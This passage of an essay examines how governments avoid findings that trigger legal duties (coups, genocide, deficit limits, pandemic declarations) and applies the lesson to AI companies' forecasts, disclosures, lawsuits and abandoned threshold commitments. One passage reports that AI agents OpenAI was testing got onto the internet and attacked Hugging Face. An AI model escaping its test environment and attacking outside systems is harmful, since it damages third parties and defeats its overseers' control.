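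The administration later halted deliveries of military equipment and resumed them in March 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Egypt* (2016). It therefore imposed part of the penalty without the finding, which let it choose how much to withhold and for how long. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Egypt, Obama, Coups, and Law*, which is critical of the administration, cites contacts in Congress who said that almost four months after the coup, officials were asking for a change in the law so that aid could continue, while still saying that they need not call the event a coup. The same piece recalls that in 2011 the administration denied that US forces were engaged in "hostilities" in Libya, a word that would have started a legal time limit on the operation. About 100 American aircraft were taking part, and their crews were receiving danger pay.

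Egypt is the famous case partly because it was unusual. Newsday listed Mali, Madagascar, Honduras and Pakistan among the countries that had lost aid after coups in roughly the previous decade. After the army seized power in Myanmar in February 2021, the State Department took one day to call it a coup. Myanmar's government received very little American aid, so the finding put little at risk. The department took about eleven weeks to reach the same finding on Niger in 2023, where the United States had a drone base. These cases fit the calculation described earlier, in which a leader has more reason to stay silent when a finding would impose a heavier duty.

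Officials may also avoid a finding that creates no legal duty to act. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, a US government paper warned that a "genocide finding could commit U.S.G. to actually 'do something'" (Democracy Now!'s *Refusing to Call It Genocide*). On 21 May, Secretary of State Warren Christopher allowed officials to speak of "acts of genocide", but he did not publicly use the word "genocide" on its own until 10 June, according to *The US and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994*. When a reporter asked how many acts of genocide make a genocide, a spokeswoman said she was not in a position to answer. Yet a White House lawyer, Alan Kreczko, had advised on 26 May that a finding would create no legal obligation to act, though it would "increase political pressure to do something about it" (New Hampshire Public Radio (2014)). The National Security Archive found that officials knew a great deal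 and still decided against intervening. A government can also make the finding and do little. Ten years later, Secretary of State Colin Powell declared a genocide in Darfur and added that the finding required no new action.

### Deficit targets and hopeful budgets

Budget laws often rely on forecasts, because a government must decide its spending before it knows how much tax it will collect. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985 set a limit on the US federal deficit that fell each year and reached zero in 1991. If the official deficit projection at the start of a budget year exceeded the limit by more than $10 billion, the law required automatic cuts to defence and many domestic programmes to remove the whole excess.

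| Budget year | Limit set in 1985 ($ billion) | Limit after 1987 revision ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

Because of the $10 billion margin, a small change in the forecast could avert large cuts. In 1990, when the limit was $100 billion, a projected deficit of $110 billion required no cuts, but one of $111 billion required $11 billion in cuts. Federal revenue was about $1 trillion a year, so a forecast of slightly faster economic growth could raise projected revenue by 1% and lower the projected deficit by about $10 billion. Once the year had begun, the law imposed no penalty if the deficit turned out higher than projected.

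Congress had tried to keep the president from controlling the forecast. The 1985 act gave the final say to the Comptroller General, who heads the government's audit office. The Supreme Court struck this down in 1986 because Congress could not give executive power to an official it could remove. A 1987 revision gave the decision to the White House budget office, which had to defend the president's spending plans. In October 1988 that office projected a deficit just under the $146 billion that would have triggered cuts. The actual deficit was $153 billion. Congress cooperated, and even moved a military payday so that its cost fell in a different budget year.

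It is hard to say how much of the optimism the law caused. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) reviews a study in which Alan Auerbach found that the budget office overestimated revenue from 1986 to 1993 and underestimated it over the next six years. Another study it reviews found that forecasts of tax receipts were biased throughout 1963 to 2003, so the bias began before the act and continued after it. Much of the overshoot in 1990 came from the rescue of failed savings banks and from a recession, and a more honest forecaster might have missed both.

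The act did have some effect. Cuts of $11.7 billion took effect in March 1986, and the deficit fell by about $70 billion the following year, though a one-off surge in tax revenue helped. By autumn 1990, even the White House was projecting a deficit so large that the law would have required cuts of more than $80 billion. Congress then replaced the deficit limits with caps on the spending it approved each year, which it could meet by its own decisions regardless of the economy.

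### Euro-area forecasts near the 3% limit

Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. Exceeding the limit embarrasses a government and could in theory lead to sanctions. The government can delay both by forecasting that the deficit will soon fall back below 3%, and can later blame events if it doesn't.

Frankel and Schreger looked for this in the official budget forecasts of 17 European countries, some in the euro and some outside it. Most of the data came from plans that EU members have had to submit every year since 1999, and for most countries the data ran to 2011. On average, the forecasts overstated the budget balance by 0.5% of GDP one year ahead, 1.3% two years ahead and 2.4% three years ahead.

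Before the financial crisis, euro governments almost never admitted that they were going to break the deficit rule, and only one of their two-year-ahead forecasts showed a deficit above 3%. Yet their actual deficits exceeded 3% more often than those of countries outside the euro.

The researchers then compared governments that were already above 3% with those that were not, controlling for the year, the size of the deficit and the state of the economy. Being above the limit increased the optimism of one-year forecasts by about 1.8% of GDP more in euro countries than elsewhere. A bias of that size could turn a likely deficit of 4.5% into a forecast of 2.7%. The estimate for two-year forecasts was about 2.2%, but it was less certain. Euro membership alone made no clear difference, so the extra optimism appeared mainly in euro countries that were already above the limit.

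These estimates may be inflated by the financial crisis, which hit several of the countries with the most over-optimistic forecasts especially hard and made their forecasts look worse. The study also can't separate the effect of the 3% line from the general difficulty of running a large deficit. When the analysis allowed for euro countries' forecasts becoming steadily more optimistic as their deficits grew, the extra effect of being over the line was no longer statistically significant.

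Other countries' forecasts suggest that incentives matter. Frankel and Schreger cite research showing that Britain and Sweden, which were not trying to join the euro, tended to overestimate their deficits. Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, perhaps because it had adopted a balanced-budget target and did not want to miss it. Governments have a reason to make a forecast look good if they will be judged on the forecast itself, but to predict something worse and then beat it if they will be judged on the result. An AI company would face the same incentives, depending on whether a law was triggered by its forecasts or punished it for missing them.

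### Independent forecasters

One remedy is to assign the forecasting to someone who doesn't have to make the cuts. Chile's government must base its budget on forecasts from a panel of outside experts. Several European countries have fiscal councils, which are independent public bodies that examine the government's budget plans. Some publish their own budget forecasts, but when Frankel and Schreger wrote, no EU government was legally required to use them.

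Even so, governments' forecasts were less optimistic where a fiscal council published competing forecasts. Among euro countries above the 3% deficit limit, the bias was smaller by 2.7% of GDP one year ahead and 2.8% two years ahead, enough to cancel the extra optimism associated with breaking the limit. Ministers probably find it harder to promise a quick recovery when a public body has just predicted a slow one.

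The study doesn't prove that the councils caused the difference. As Frankel and Schreger acknowledge, a country that cares about honest forecasts may be more likely both to make them and to set up a council. They also had to assume that each council had done the same work since it was founded, because the data described only its current role. And they could not explain one very odd result. Outside the euro, governments above 3% made *more* optimistic two-year forecasts if an independent forecaster existed, by about 4.5% of GDP. This result suggests that a few countries may be driving the two-year estimates.

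Since 2013, EU law has required euro members to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) linked having a fiscal council to more accurate and less optimistic forecasts, though it had trouble separating cause from effect. Independent forecasters can still make honest mistakes. In 2010, Britain moved its official forecasts from the Treasury to a new Office for Budget Responsibility, which then spent years predicting a recovery in productivity that didn't come.

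### A Medicare board with no members

In 2010, the United States tried giving an independent forecaster power over spending on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. The Affordable Care Act required Medicare's chief actuary to project each year how fast spending per patient would grow over a five-year period. If the projection exceeded a target tied to inflation, and later to economic growth, a new board set up to control Medicare's costs had to propose savings. Those savings would take effect automatically unless Congress passed its own plan to save as much.

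The actuary is a career professional whose projections politicians cannot easily change, and nobody seems to have manipulated this forecast. Spending grew slowly. In 2013 the actuary projected growth of about 1.2% a year against a target of about 3%, and the projections stayed below the target until Congress abolished the board in February 2018.

By then no president had appointed anyone to the board. If it had stayed empty, the health secretary would have had to propose the savings instead. Opponents in both parties disliked handing such decisions to unelected experts, and doctors and hospitals feared cuts in their fees. Medicare's trustees had projected in 2017 that the trigger would be met in 2021, so Congress repealed the board before it had made any cuts or saved any money. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that repeal would cost $17.5 billion over ten years.

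An older Medicare trigger did take effect, but it led to little action. A 2003 law required the president to propose legislation whenever Medicare's trustees forecast, two years in a row, that general taxes would soon pay for more than 45% of the programme. The trustees issued the warning in 2007. President George W. Bush sent Congress a bill in February 2008, and that summer the House voted to suspend the rule that would have required it to consider such a bill.

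### The pandemic declaration of 2009

In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) used a six-phase scale for new kinds of influenza. Phase 6, a pandemic, required sustained outbreaks in the general population in at least two regions of the world. The scale measured how far a virus had spread but not how ill it made people.

Several European governments had signed standby contracts with vaccine makers that would take effect when WHO declared a phase 6 pandemic, the top level of its alert scale. In spring 2009 a new H1N1 virus, known as swine flu, spread from North America. It was soon clear that most patients recovered quickly. At a meeting in May, ministers from Britain, Japan and other countries urged WHO to consider severity as well as spread before it moved to phase 6. On 11 June, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared a pandemic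 anyway, and the contracts took effect.

Chan was not going to pay for the vaccines, so she had less reason than the ministers to avoid the finding. Critics suspected a bias towards making it. In 2010 the medical journal *BMJ* reported that some experts who had helped write WHO's pandemic guidance had received money from drug companies. The following year, an outside review committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the declaration, but it criticised WHO for having no good measure of severity.

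Many governments had bought far more vaccine than they needed. France ordered 94 million doses, cancelled 50 million of them in January 2010 and vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. The contracts may still have been reasonable, because vaccine makers need months to produce doses and nobody knew in June whether the virus would become more dangerous. Later estimates put the worldwide death toll in the first year between about 150,000 and 575,000. But governments had tied a large purchase to how widely the virus had spread, when they cared about how severe it was.

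In 2013, new WHO guidance cut the six pandemic phases to four and told countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments, so a global declaration would no longer determine each country's response. This made another unnecessary purchase less likely, but it also returned the decision to governments that might prefer to wait. After WHO issued its highest formal alert over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, many countries did little for weeks. An independent panel later called February 2020 a "lost month".

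### Triggers that worked

People remember the triggers that failed, partly because officials had to say something absurd to avoid them. A trigger that works may get little notice beyond a paragraph in an official gazette. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons on 28 May 1998, and two days later Clinton (1998), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting the Detonation of a Nuclear Device*, made the finding and ordered the sanctions that the law required. Nobody could argue about whether Pakistan "possessed" a nuclear device, because it had announced the tests and seismometers around the world had recorded them.

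The sanctions were hard to keep in place. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* notes that Congress had exempted food and farm exports by 14 July. This allowed Pakistan to buy American winter wheat on credit. That October Congress let the president waive many of the other sanctions. Lawmakers had also lost faith in the sanctions, which were meant to deter a test and could not undo the one Pakistan had already carried out.

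Congress later created a budget trigger that needed no forecast. A 2011 law gave a committee of 12 lawmakers until November of that year to agree on how to reduce the deficit, and it required automatic spending cuts if Congress passed no plan. The committee failed, and after a two-month delay, cuts of about $85 billion began in March 2013, although leaders of both parties had called them a bad way to save money. Anyone could see that no plan had passed, so the White House budget office could not avoid the cuts by assuming higher growth. Congress softened the cuts in later years, but it had to vote openly to do it.

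Official statistics can serve the same purpose if the people who compile them don't bear the consequences. American states pay extra weeks of unemployment benefit once the share of insured workers claiming it reaches 5% and is at least 20% higher than in the same season of the previous two years, so no governor has to declare a recession. Some AI companies, by contrast, have struggled to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The benefit rule is also easier to enforce than the Pressler Amendment or a deficit limit, since few governors object to payments to their own voters.

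## What AI companies gain from vague and from precise forecasts

AI companies rarely have a legal duty to act on their own forecasts, so what they publish depends more on how investors, recruits, rivals, regulators and courts may respond. These audiences want different things. In 2025 and 2026, companies often gave dates for the progress they hoped to make but said less about when their systems would cross danger thresholds.

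### Dates for progress and for danger

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI would be able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028. The Information called this a "very specific prediction". Sam Altman, the chief executive, presented the same dates as goals and said the company might "totally fail" to meet them.

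OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had met its first goal, a research intern, and was making strong progress towards an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The intern goal had an event and a date, but no probability and no test that outsiders could apply. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. OpenAI published rising success rates, but an AI classifier judged the results, and the company excluded cases with unclear outcomes. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. OpenAI also reported that its research staff used 3.1 workdays of AI labour for every human workday.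 eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to AI agents, but not how many researchers they could replace. The goal was still more informative than "soon", because OpenAI would have found it hard to hide having nothing like an intern by September.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about danger. On 7 August it found early evidence that its new model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its frontier safety framework. It told the public a month later, and gave no date for any future danger threshold. Yet its March 2028 goal for an automated researcher is partly a danger forecast, because the same framework lists AI's ability to improve itself as a risk. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself, and it has set no date for the safeguards.

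There are counterexamples. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that it expected upcoming models to reach its "high" threshold for biological risk. A month later it treated a new product as having reached that level. The warning was right, although it gave no date. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told US senators in July 2023 that there was a substantial risk of AI enabling many more people to carry out large biological attacks within two to three years. That was about as specific as the forecast of progress Anthropic gave the White House in March 2025, that AI would match Nobel prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027.

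Google DeepMind provides the best counterexample. In March 2024 Phuong and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, tested the company's models for skills such as hacking and deception. They also paid outside professional forecasters to predict when AI systems would pass tests like these, and published the predictions, with median dates mostly in the second half of the 2020s. These forecasts were precise, and somebody could check them later by running the tests. DeepMind had less to fear from them than from a forecast of its own, because the forecasters were outsiders and the company had not yet published a frontier safety framework.

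DeepMind has given both vague and precise forecasts. In a paper published in April 2025, it called AGI plausible by 2030 without saying how likely that was. Shane Legg, one of its founders, has said for years that there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. AI companies do warn about danger, sometimes very loudly, but OpenAI is the clearest case of a company that names a month for a technical goal and gives only a general warning about the risks.

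### What companies mean by "AGI"

A forecast with a date and a probability is still vague if the event it predicts can mean almost anything. A company that never picks a definition of AGI could announce it tomorrow or deny it for another decade without contradicting itself. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it said that AGI might have arrived or become imminent, according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. By some older definitions, AGI had arrived several years earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks it came when AI systems mastered language. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than today's models need.

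In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) used the term AGI without defining it or giving a date, and stressed how unpredictable the future is. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that vagueness about AGI helps technology leaders raise money while avoiding accountability. They quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition". But companies can evidently be exact about AGI when a contract depends on it. Hanna and Bender also mention that OpenAI's charter defines the term, and that a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied it to $100 billion in profit.

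However, the term was already vague before it became valuable. Musser traces it to researchers who wanted the field to be ambitious again after the lean years of the 1990s. One of them, Ben Goertzel, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". A company that wanted to be clear could avoid the term, as OpenAI did when it set a goal of building an automated research intern.

### Investors, recruits, rivals and regulators

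AI companies need huge sums long before they can show investors the systems the money will pay for. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. An early date for powerful AI makes such spending easier to justify, but investors don't always ask for a precise date. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank was about to put billions into data centres for OpenAI, said only that AGI was coming "very, very soon".

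In its S-1, the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

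Investors can sue a company for leaving out an important risk. A forecast that turns out wrong could also lead to a lawsuit, and the legal protection that US law gives to many corporate forecasts doesn't cover a first sale of shares. Lawyers therefore have good reason to name every danger without giving probabilities. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger, mentioning extinction only briefly while making AI that improves itself the core of the business plan. An investor could read all 69,800 words without learning whether the company put the risk of a catastrophe at 1% or 25%.

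Recruits' preferences are harder to determine. An early date may attract people who want to work on a breakthrough and repel those who think the company is reckless, while frank warnings may help the company hire safety researchers. A dated goal also helps existing staff plan their work together. The company does not have to publish the date for any of this, but a date known to thousands of employees would be hard to keep secret.

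A precise forecast can help rivals by revealing what a company's unreleased systems can do. It can also push rivals to move faster, since a competitor that believes OpenAI will have an automated researcher in March 2028 may aim for 2027. Talking openly about slowing down now carries legal risk too. In September 2026, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), subscribers' lawyers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If a company announced that it expected to need a pause in 2027 and would pause if its rivals did, such plaintiffs might cite the announcement as evidence of an agreement.

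Some chief executives have supported slowing development so that safety measures can catch up (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*), although companies might be expected to hide forecasts that AI will become dangerous soon from regulators, who could respond with strict rules. OpenAI wants a law that would make all leading companies publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Such a law would require the same disclosure from all of them, so no company would help its competitors by disclosing alone.

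Restrictions may also burden companies less than they fear. After OpenAI found that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, it restricted the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved their work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. This would be a low value of K, the burden of the duty in the leader's inequality from earlier. K may be much higher when a company has to delay a product that customers are waiting for.

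### Lawsuits that quote the companies' own warnings

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models (Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026)). In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs wrote that the defendants "are not wrong" in their warnings about the danger.

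The plaintiffs quoted Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon". They cited DeepMind's paper on AGI by 2030 and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also used Anthropic's share filing, amended that week, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

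Of these warnings, only Amodei's included a number, and it had no date and no definition of "badly". Vague wording didn't keep the other statements out of the lawsuit. A lawyer trying to show that a company knew about a danger can quote "the end of the world" as easily as "25% by 2030". The suit gives companies a reason to stop warning people, but much less reason to replace a precise warning with a vague one.

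California's attorney general sued OpenAI the same month, after hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The state also says OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while assuring the public that its safeguards were adequate.

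The state's case relies mostly on what OpenAI allegedly knew about its existing models and test environment, and on the gap between its assurances and its conduct. It doesn't depend on a forecast that an attack would happen in July, so OpenAI couldn't have avoided these allegations just by refusing to predict when AI would become good at hacking.

Giving dates for progress can also cause legal trouble for AI companies. Claims Journal reports that eight states have asked courts to bar OpenAI from developing AI that improves itself unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Those states can use OpenAI's goal for March 2028 to estimate roughly how much time they have.

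In other disputes, vague wording may help a company. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released a coding model. A new California law had made those commitments legally binding. OpenAI replied that it had complied, and that the relevant language in its framework was ambiguous. An exact commitment would have made that reply harder to defend, but it might also have prevented the dispute if OpenAI had clearly kept it.

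### Whether a written forecast raises liability

US courts often judge negligence with a rule that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this rule, a company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose better containment for AI tests would cost $5 million and could prevent a loss of $100 million. Leaving it out would be negligent if the risk of that loss were above 5%. If the company had internally forecast a 20% risk, a victim's lawyer could show that it had skipped a $5 million precaution against an expected loss of $20 million. If the company had forecast a 2% risk and could show that it had made the estimate carefully, the forecast would help its defence.

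Without a forecast, jurors have to estimate the risk after they know the harm has happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. Of those deciding beforehand, 24% thought it should, while 57% of those told that the flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to. A company that believed the risk was low would therefore benefit from having recorded that forecast beforehand.

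A written forecast of a high risk does the most harm in court to a company that then does nothing about the risk. The forecast can also lead to punitive damages, which can apply in California when a defendant consciously disregards other people's safety. A company that makes the same forecast and pays for the precaution can show a jury a good record.

Jurors don't always reason this way. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?*, gave about 500 people hypothetical cases in which a company had decided against a safety improvement. They tended to punish the company more if it had first compared the costs and benefits, perhaps because putting a price on lives looked callous. An AI company could therefore follow the Hand rule, skip a precaution that wasn't worth its cost, and still be punished more because it had written down its analysis.

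The rule also matters less in suits like the nonprofits', which seek a court order instead of damages. A high forecast would support the nonprofits' claim that the danger is continuing, however careful the company had been. Neither that case nor California's has produced a ruling on what the companies' warnings prove.

### What earnings forecasts show about fear of lawsuits

Far more evidence exists on companies' forecasts of their own profits, known as earnings guidance. *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (Skinner, 1994) studied 93 US companies. They tended to give a figure or range for the whole year's earnings when they had good news, but more often described bad news in words and discussed only the current quarter. AI companies similarly give dates for their goals but keep their warnings general.

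Skinner also found that companies warned investors before about 25% of large disappointments but before fewer than 10% of other results. One likely reason is that they feared being sued for keeping quiet, since an early warning means fewer shareholders buy at too high a price.

Lawsuits can also make forecasts vaguer. *The Effect of Legal Environment on Voluntary Disclosure* (Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough, 2002) compared managers' forecasts in the United States and Canada, where lawsuits against companies were less common. Canadian managers issued forecasts more often, and their forecasts were more precise and looked further ahead. But the two countries differ in other ways, so lawsuits may not explain the whole gap.

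Changes in the law provide a better test, but the results conflict. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found that companies issued more forecasts after state laws made it harder for shareholders to sue managers on the company's behalf. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) found that companies issued fewer forecasts when legal changes made it harder to sue for investors who say they were misled, mainly because the companies gave fewer warnings of bad news. The kind of lawsuit seems to matter, since managers can be punished for what they say in some suits and for keeping quiet in others.

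Being sued seems to make managers more guarded. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, examined 827 shareholder suits over disclosure and found that companies generally told investors less afterwards. This may be a poor strategy, because Field, Lowry and Shu (2005), in *Does Disclosure Deter or Trigger Litigation?*, found some evidence that disclosure prevents lawsuits, once they accounted for companies in trouble disclosing more.

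An AI company that sells shares to the public will face shareholder lawsuits that give it a reason to disclose bad news early, but only news that moves its share price. A hospital whose computers are attacked by an AI agent has no shares to sell before the attack, so an early warning could help only if it was specific enough for the hospital to improve its defences.

### Exxon's private forecasts and public doubt

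The oil company Exxon accurately forecast a danger from its own product while stressing doubt in public. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collects the temperature projections that Exxon's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of them were accurate. On average they predicted warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matched the projections of independent scientists.

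The researchers also gave the projections a skill score, on which 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than assuming no warming. If temperatures rise by 0.18°C per decade, for example, a forecast of 0.20°C is off by about 11% and scores about 89%. Exxon's projections averaged 72%. The projections that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Exxon's scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, which was about right.

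In public, the company emphasised how little anyone knew, as in a 2000 newspaper advertisement titled "Unsettled Science". The pace of warming was indeed uncertain, and some of the company's scientists published their work in academic journals. But its public statements implied much more uncertainty than its own projections showed. The company denies that it misled people.

American states and cities later used these documents as evidence in lawsuits, but the documents did not guarantee that Exxon would lose. In a 2019 trial, New York's attorney general argued that the company had told investors it planned with one set of carbon costs while internally using lower ones. Exxon won because the state failed to prove that this would have misled a reasonable investor.

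Exxon's case shows that a company can have a good private forecast and still publicly claim to be uncertain. We don't know whether AI companies are doing the same, because no outsider has collected their internal forecasts as was done with Exxon's. Exxon's scientists could rely on well-understood physics, while AI researchers have no comparable theory of when a model will become dangerous. AI leaders also talk about the end of the world far more freely than oil executives did. If they are misleading the public, their private forecasts could be either more or less alarming than their speeches.

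### Prediction markets inside companies

A company that wanted honest forecasts from its staff could run a prediction market like the one US intelligence analysts used, with employees trading on questions such as whether a product will launch on time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied such markets at Google, Ford and a large company they called Firm X. At all three, the markets' forecasts had a lower average squared error than those of the company's own experts, by as much as 25%. Google's employees, especially new ones, were too optimistic about outcomes that would be good for Google, and more so on days after its share price had risen. These errors shrank as the markets matured.

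Google employees started the company's prediction market in 2005, partly in the time Google gave them for side projects. They paid traders in play money that could win prizes. Although the market's forecasts were accurate, it faded after the people who ran it moved on. Other employees launched a second market in 2020.

The economist Robin Hanson, who has helped companies try prediction markets, thinks managers dislike them because they take away excuses. A manager whose project is late can usually blame an unexpected problem. That excuse is harder to believe if, for months, the staff's bets had put the project's chance of finishing on time at 20%.

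Managers may also ignore a market because they have no use for it. As in the intelligence agencies' market, a price of 20% comes without an argument, and many of the questions that are easy to settle don't matter much to executives. If managers had hated Google's market, they could have shut it down or banned awkward questions, but Google described it proudly on its official blog. It seems more likely that the market faded because managers had little use for it than because they tried to silence it.

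The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because a few full-time staff would have cost Google very little, and executives who wanted the forecasts would probably have paid for them. A better test would be whether managers stop using forecasts on questions that could embarrass them before they stop using forecasts on ordinary questions, such as next week's sales.

An AI company could run the same kind of market on when its next model will cross a danger threshold. Its researchers probably know more about this than anyone else. But the market would create a daily record of what the staff believed, and after an accident the company might have to hand that record to the victims' lawyers.

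## What happened to AI commitments tied to a threshold

AI companies have also made commitments that apply once AI reaches a stated level of ability. OpenAI promised to stop competing if a careful rival came close to AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when AGI arrived. Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI had left its promise out of a new statement of principles, OpenAI and Microsoft had stopped tying payments to AGI, and Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause.

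Perhaps the promises cost too much to keep, or rivals had not made the same ones, or nobody could tell whether AI had crossed the threshold. Each explanation corresponds to a different term in the rule that protection is worthwhile when p > C/L. An expensive promise raises the cost of protection, C. If rivals carry on, keeping the promise prevents less harm, which lowers L, the loss avoided. Poor measurement leaves people arguing about the probability, p.

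### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It worried that a late race to AGI would leave no time for safety precautions. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

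Most AI commitments take effect only once a system has a dangerous ability. OpenAI's commitment depended on a forecast, such as a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so OpenAI could have acted before AGI existed. But OpenAI did not specify who would make the forecast or what "success" meant. Suppose four evenly matched rivals each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Each has at most a 25% chance of building it first. All four meet the condition if success means building AGI at all, but none does if it means building it first.

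OpenAI also had no duty to estimate whether a safety-conscious rival was within two years of AGI. It could carry on without making that estimate, just as the US administration avoided deciding whether Egypt had had a coup. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast Nobel-level AI by early 2027, which arguably put a safety-conscious rival within two years of AGI. OpenAI kept competing, and could have replied that it didn't believe the forecast or that such a system would not be AGI.

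The promise was not among the five principles that Altman published in April 2026. He expected only periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He argued that OpenAI must be ready to change its positions as it learns, and gave the example of its worries about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, which he now calls misplaced. He said he would be open about when and why OpenAI's principles changed, but didn't explain why he had left this promise out.

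Altman did not withdraw the charter either, so OpenAI had stopped repeating the promise without cancelling it. A day later, Willison (2026) reported in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the charter's wording had not changed since at least March 2019.

The cost alone could explain why OpenAI would not want to keep its charter commitment to stand down and help a competitor. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* puts the company's value at $730 billion, and OpenAI would give up much of that by keeping the commitment. OpenAI might also be reluctant because it could stand down for one company while others kept racing, and the charter makes no exception for that. But OpenAI has never announced whether a rival met the condition, so we can't tell which reason would have decided the matter.

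### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would not have rights to AGI or later technology. The companies therefore needed a test for whether AGI had been reached, which they changed twice before abandoning it.

| Terms | How the companies would recognise AGI | What depended on it |
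|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's rights to new technology |
| 2023, as reported in December 2024 | Systems able to earn the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion | Microsoft's rights to new technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to confidential research methods |
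| April 2026 | No test | Nothing: Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and OpenAI's payments through 2030 |

In most of the cases so far, officials avoided making a finding because it would have had consequences they didn't want. OpenAI had the opposite incentive, because declaring AGI would free it from obligations to Microsoft. The loose definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was therefore risky for Microsoft, and a test based on $100 billion in profits protected it better. The profit test was still not exact, because someone would have had to forecast the earnings. Willison quotes a report by The Information that the systems needed "the ability to generate" the profits, which they could have before OpenAI had earned any of the money.

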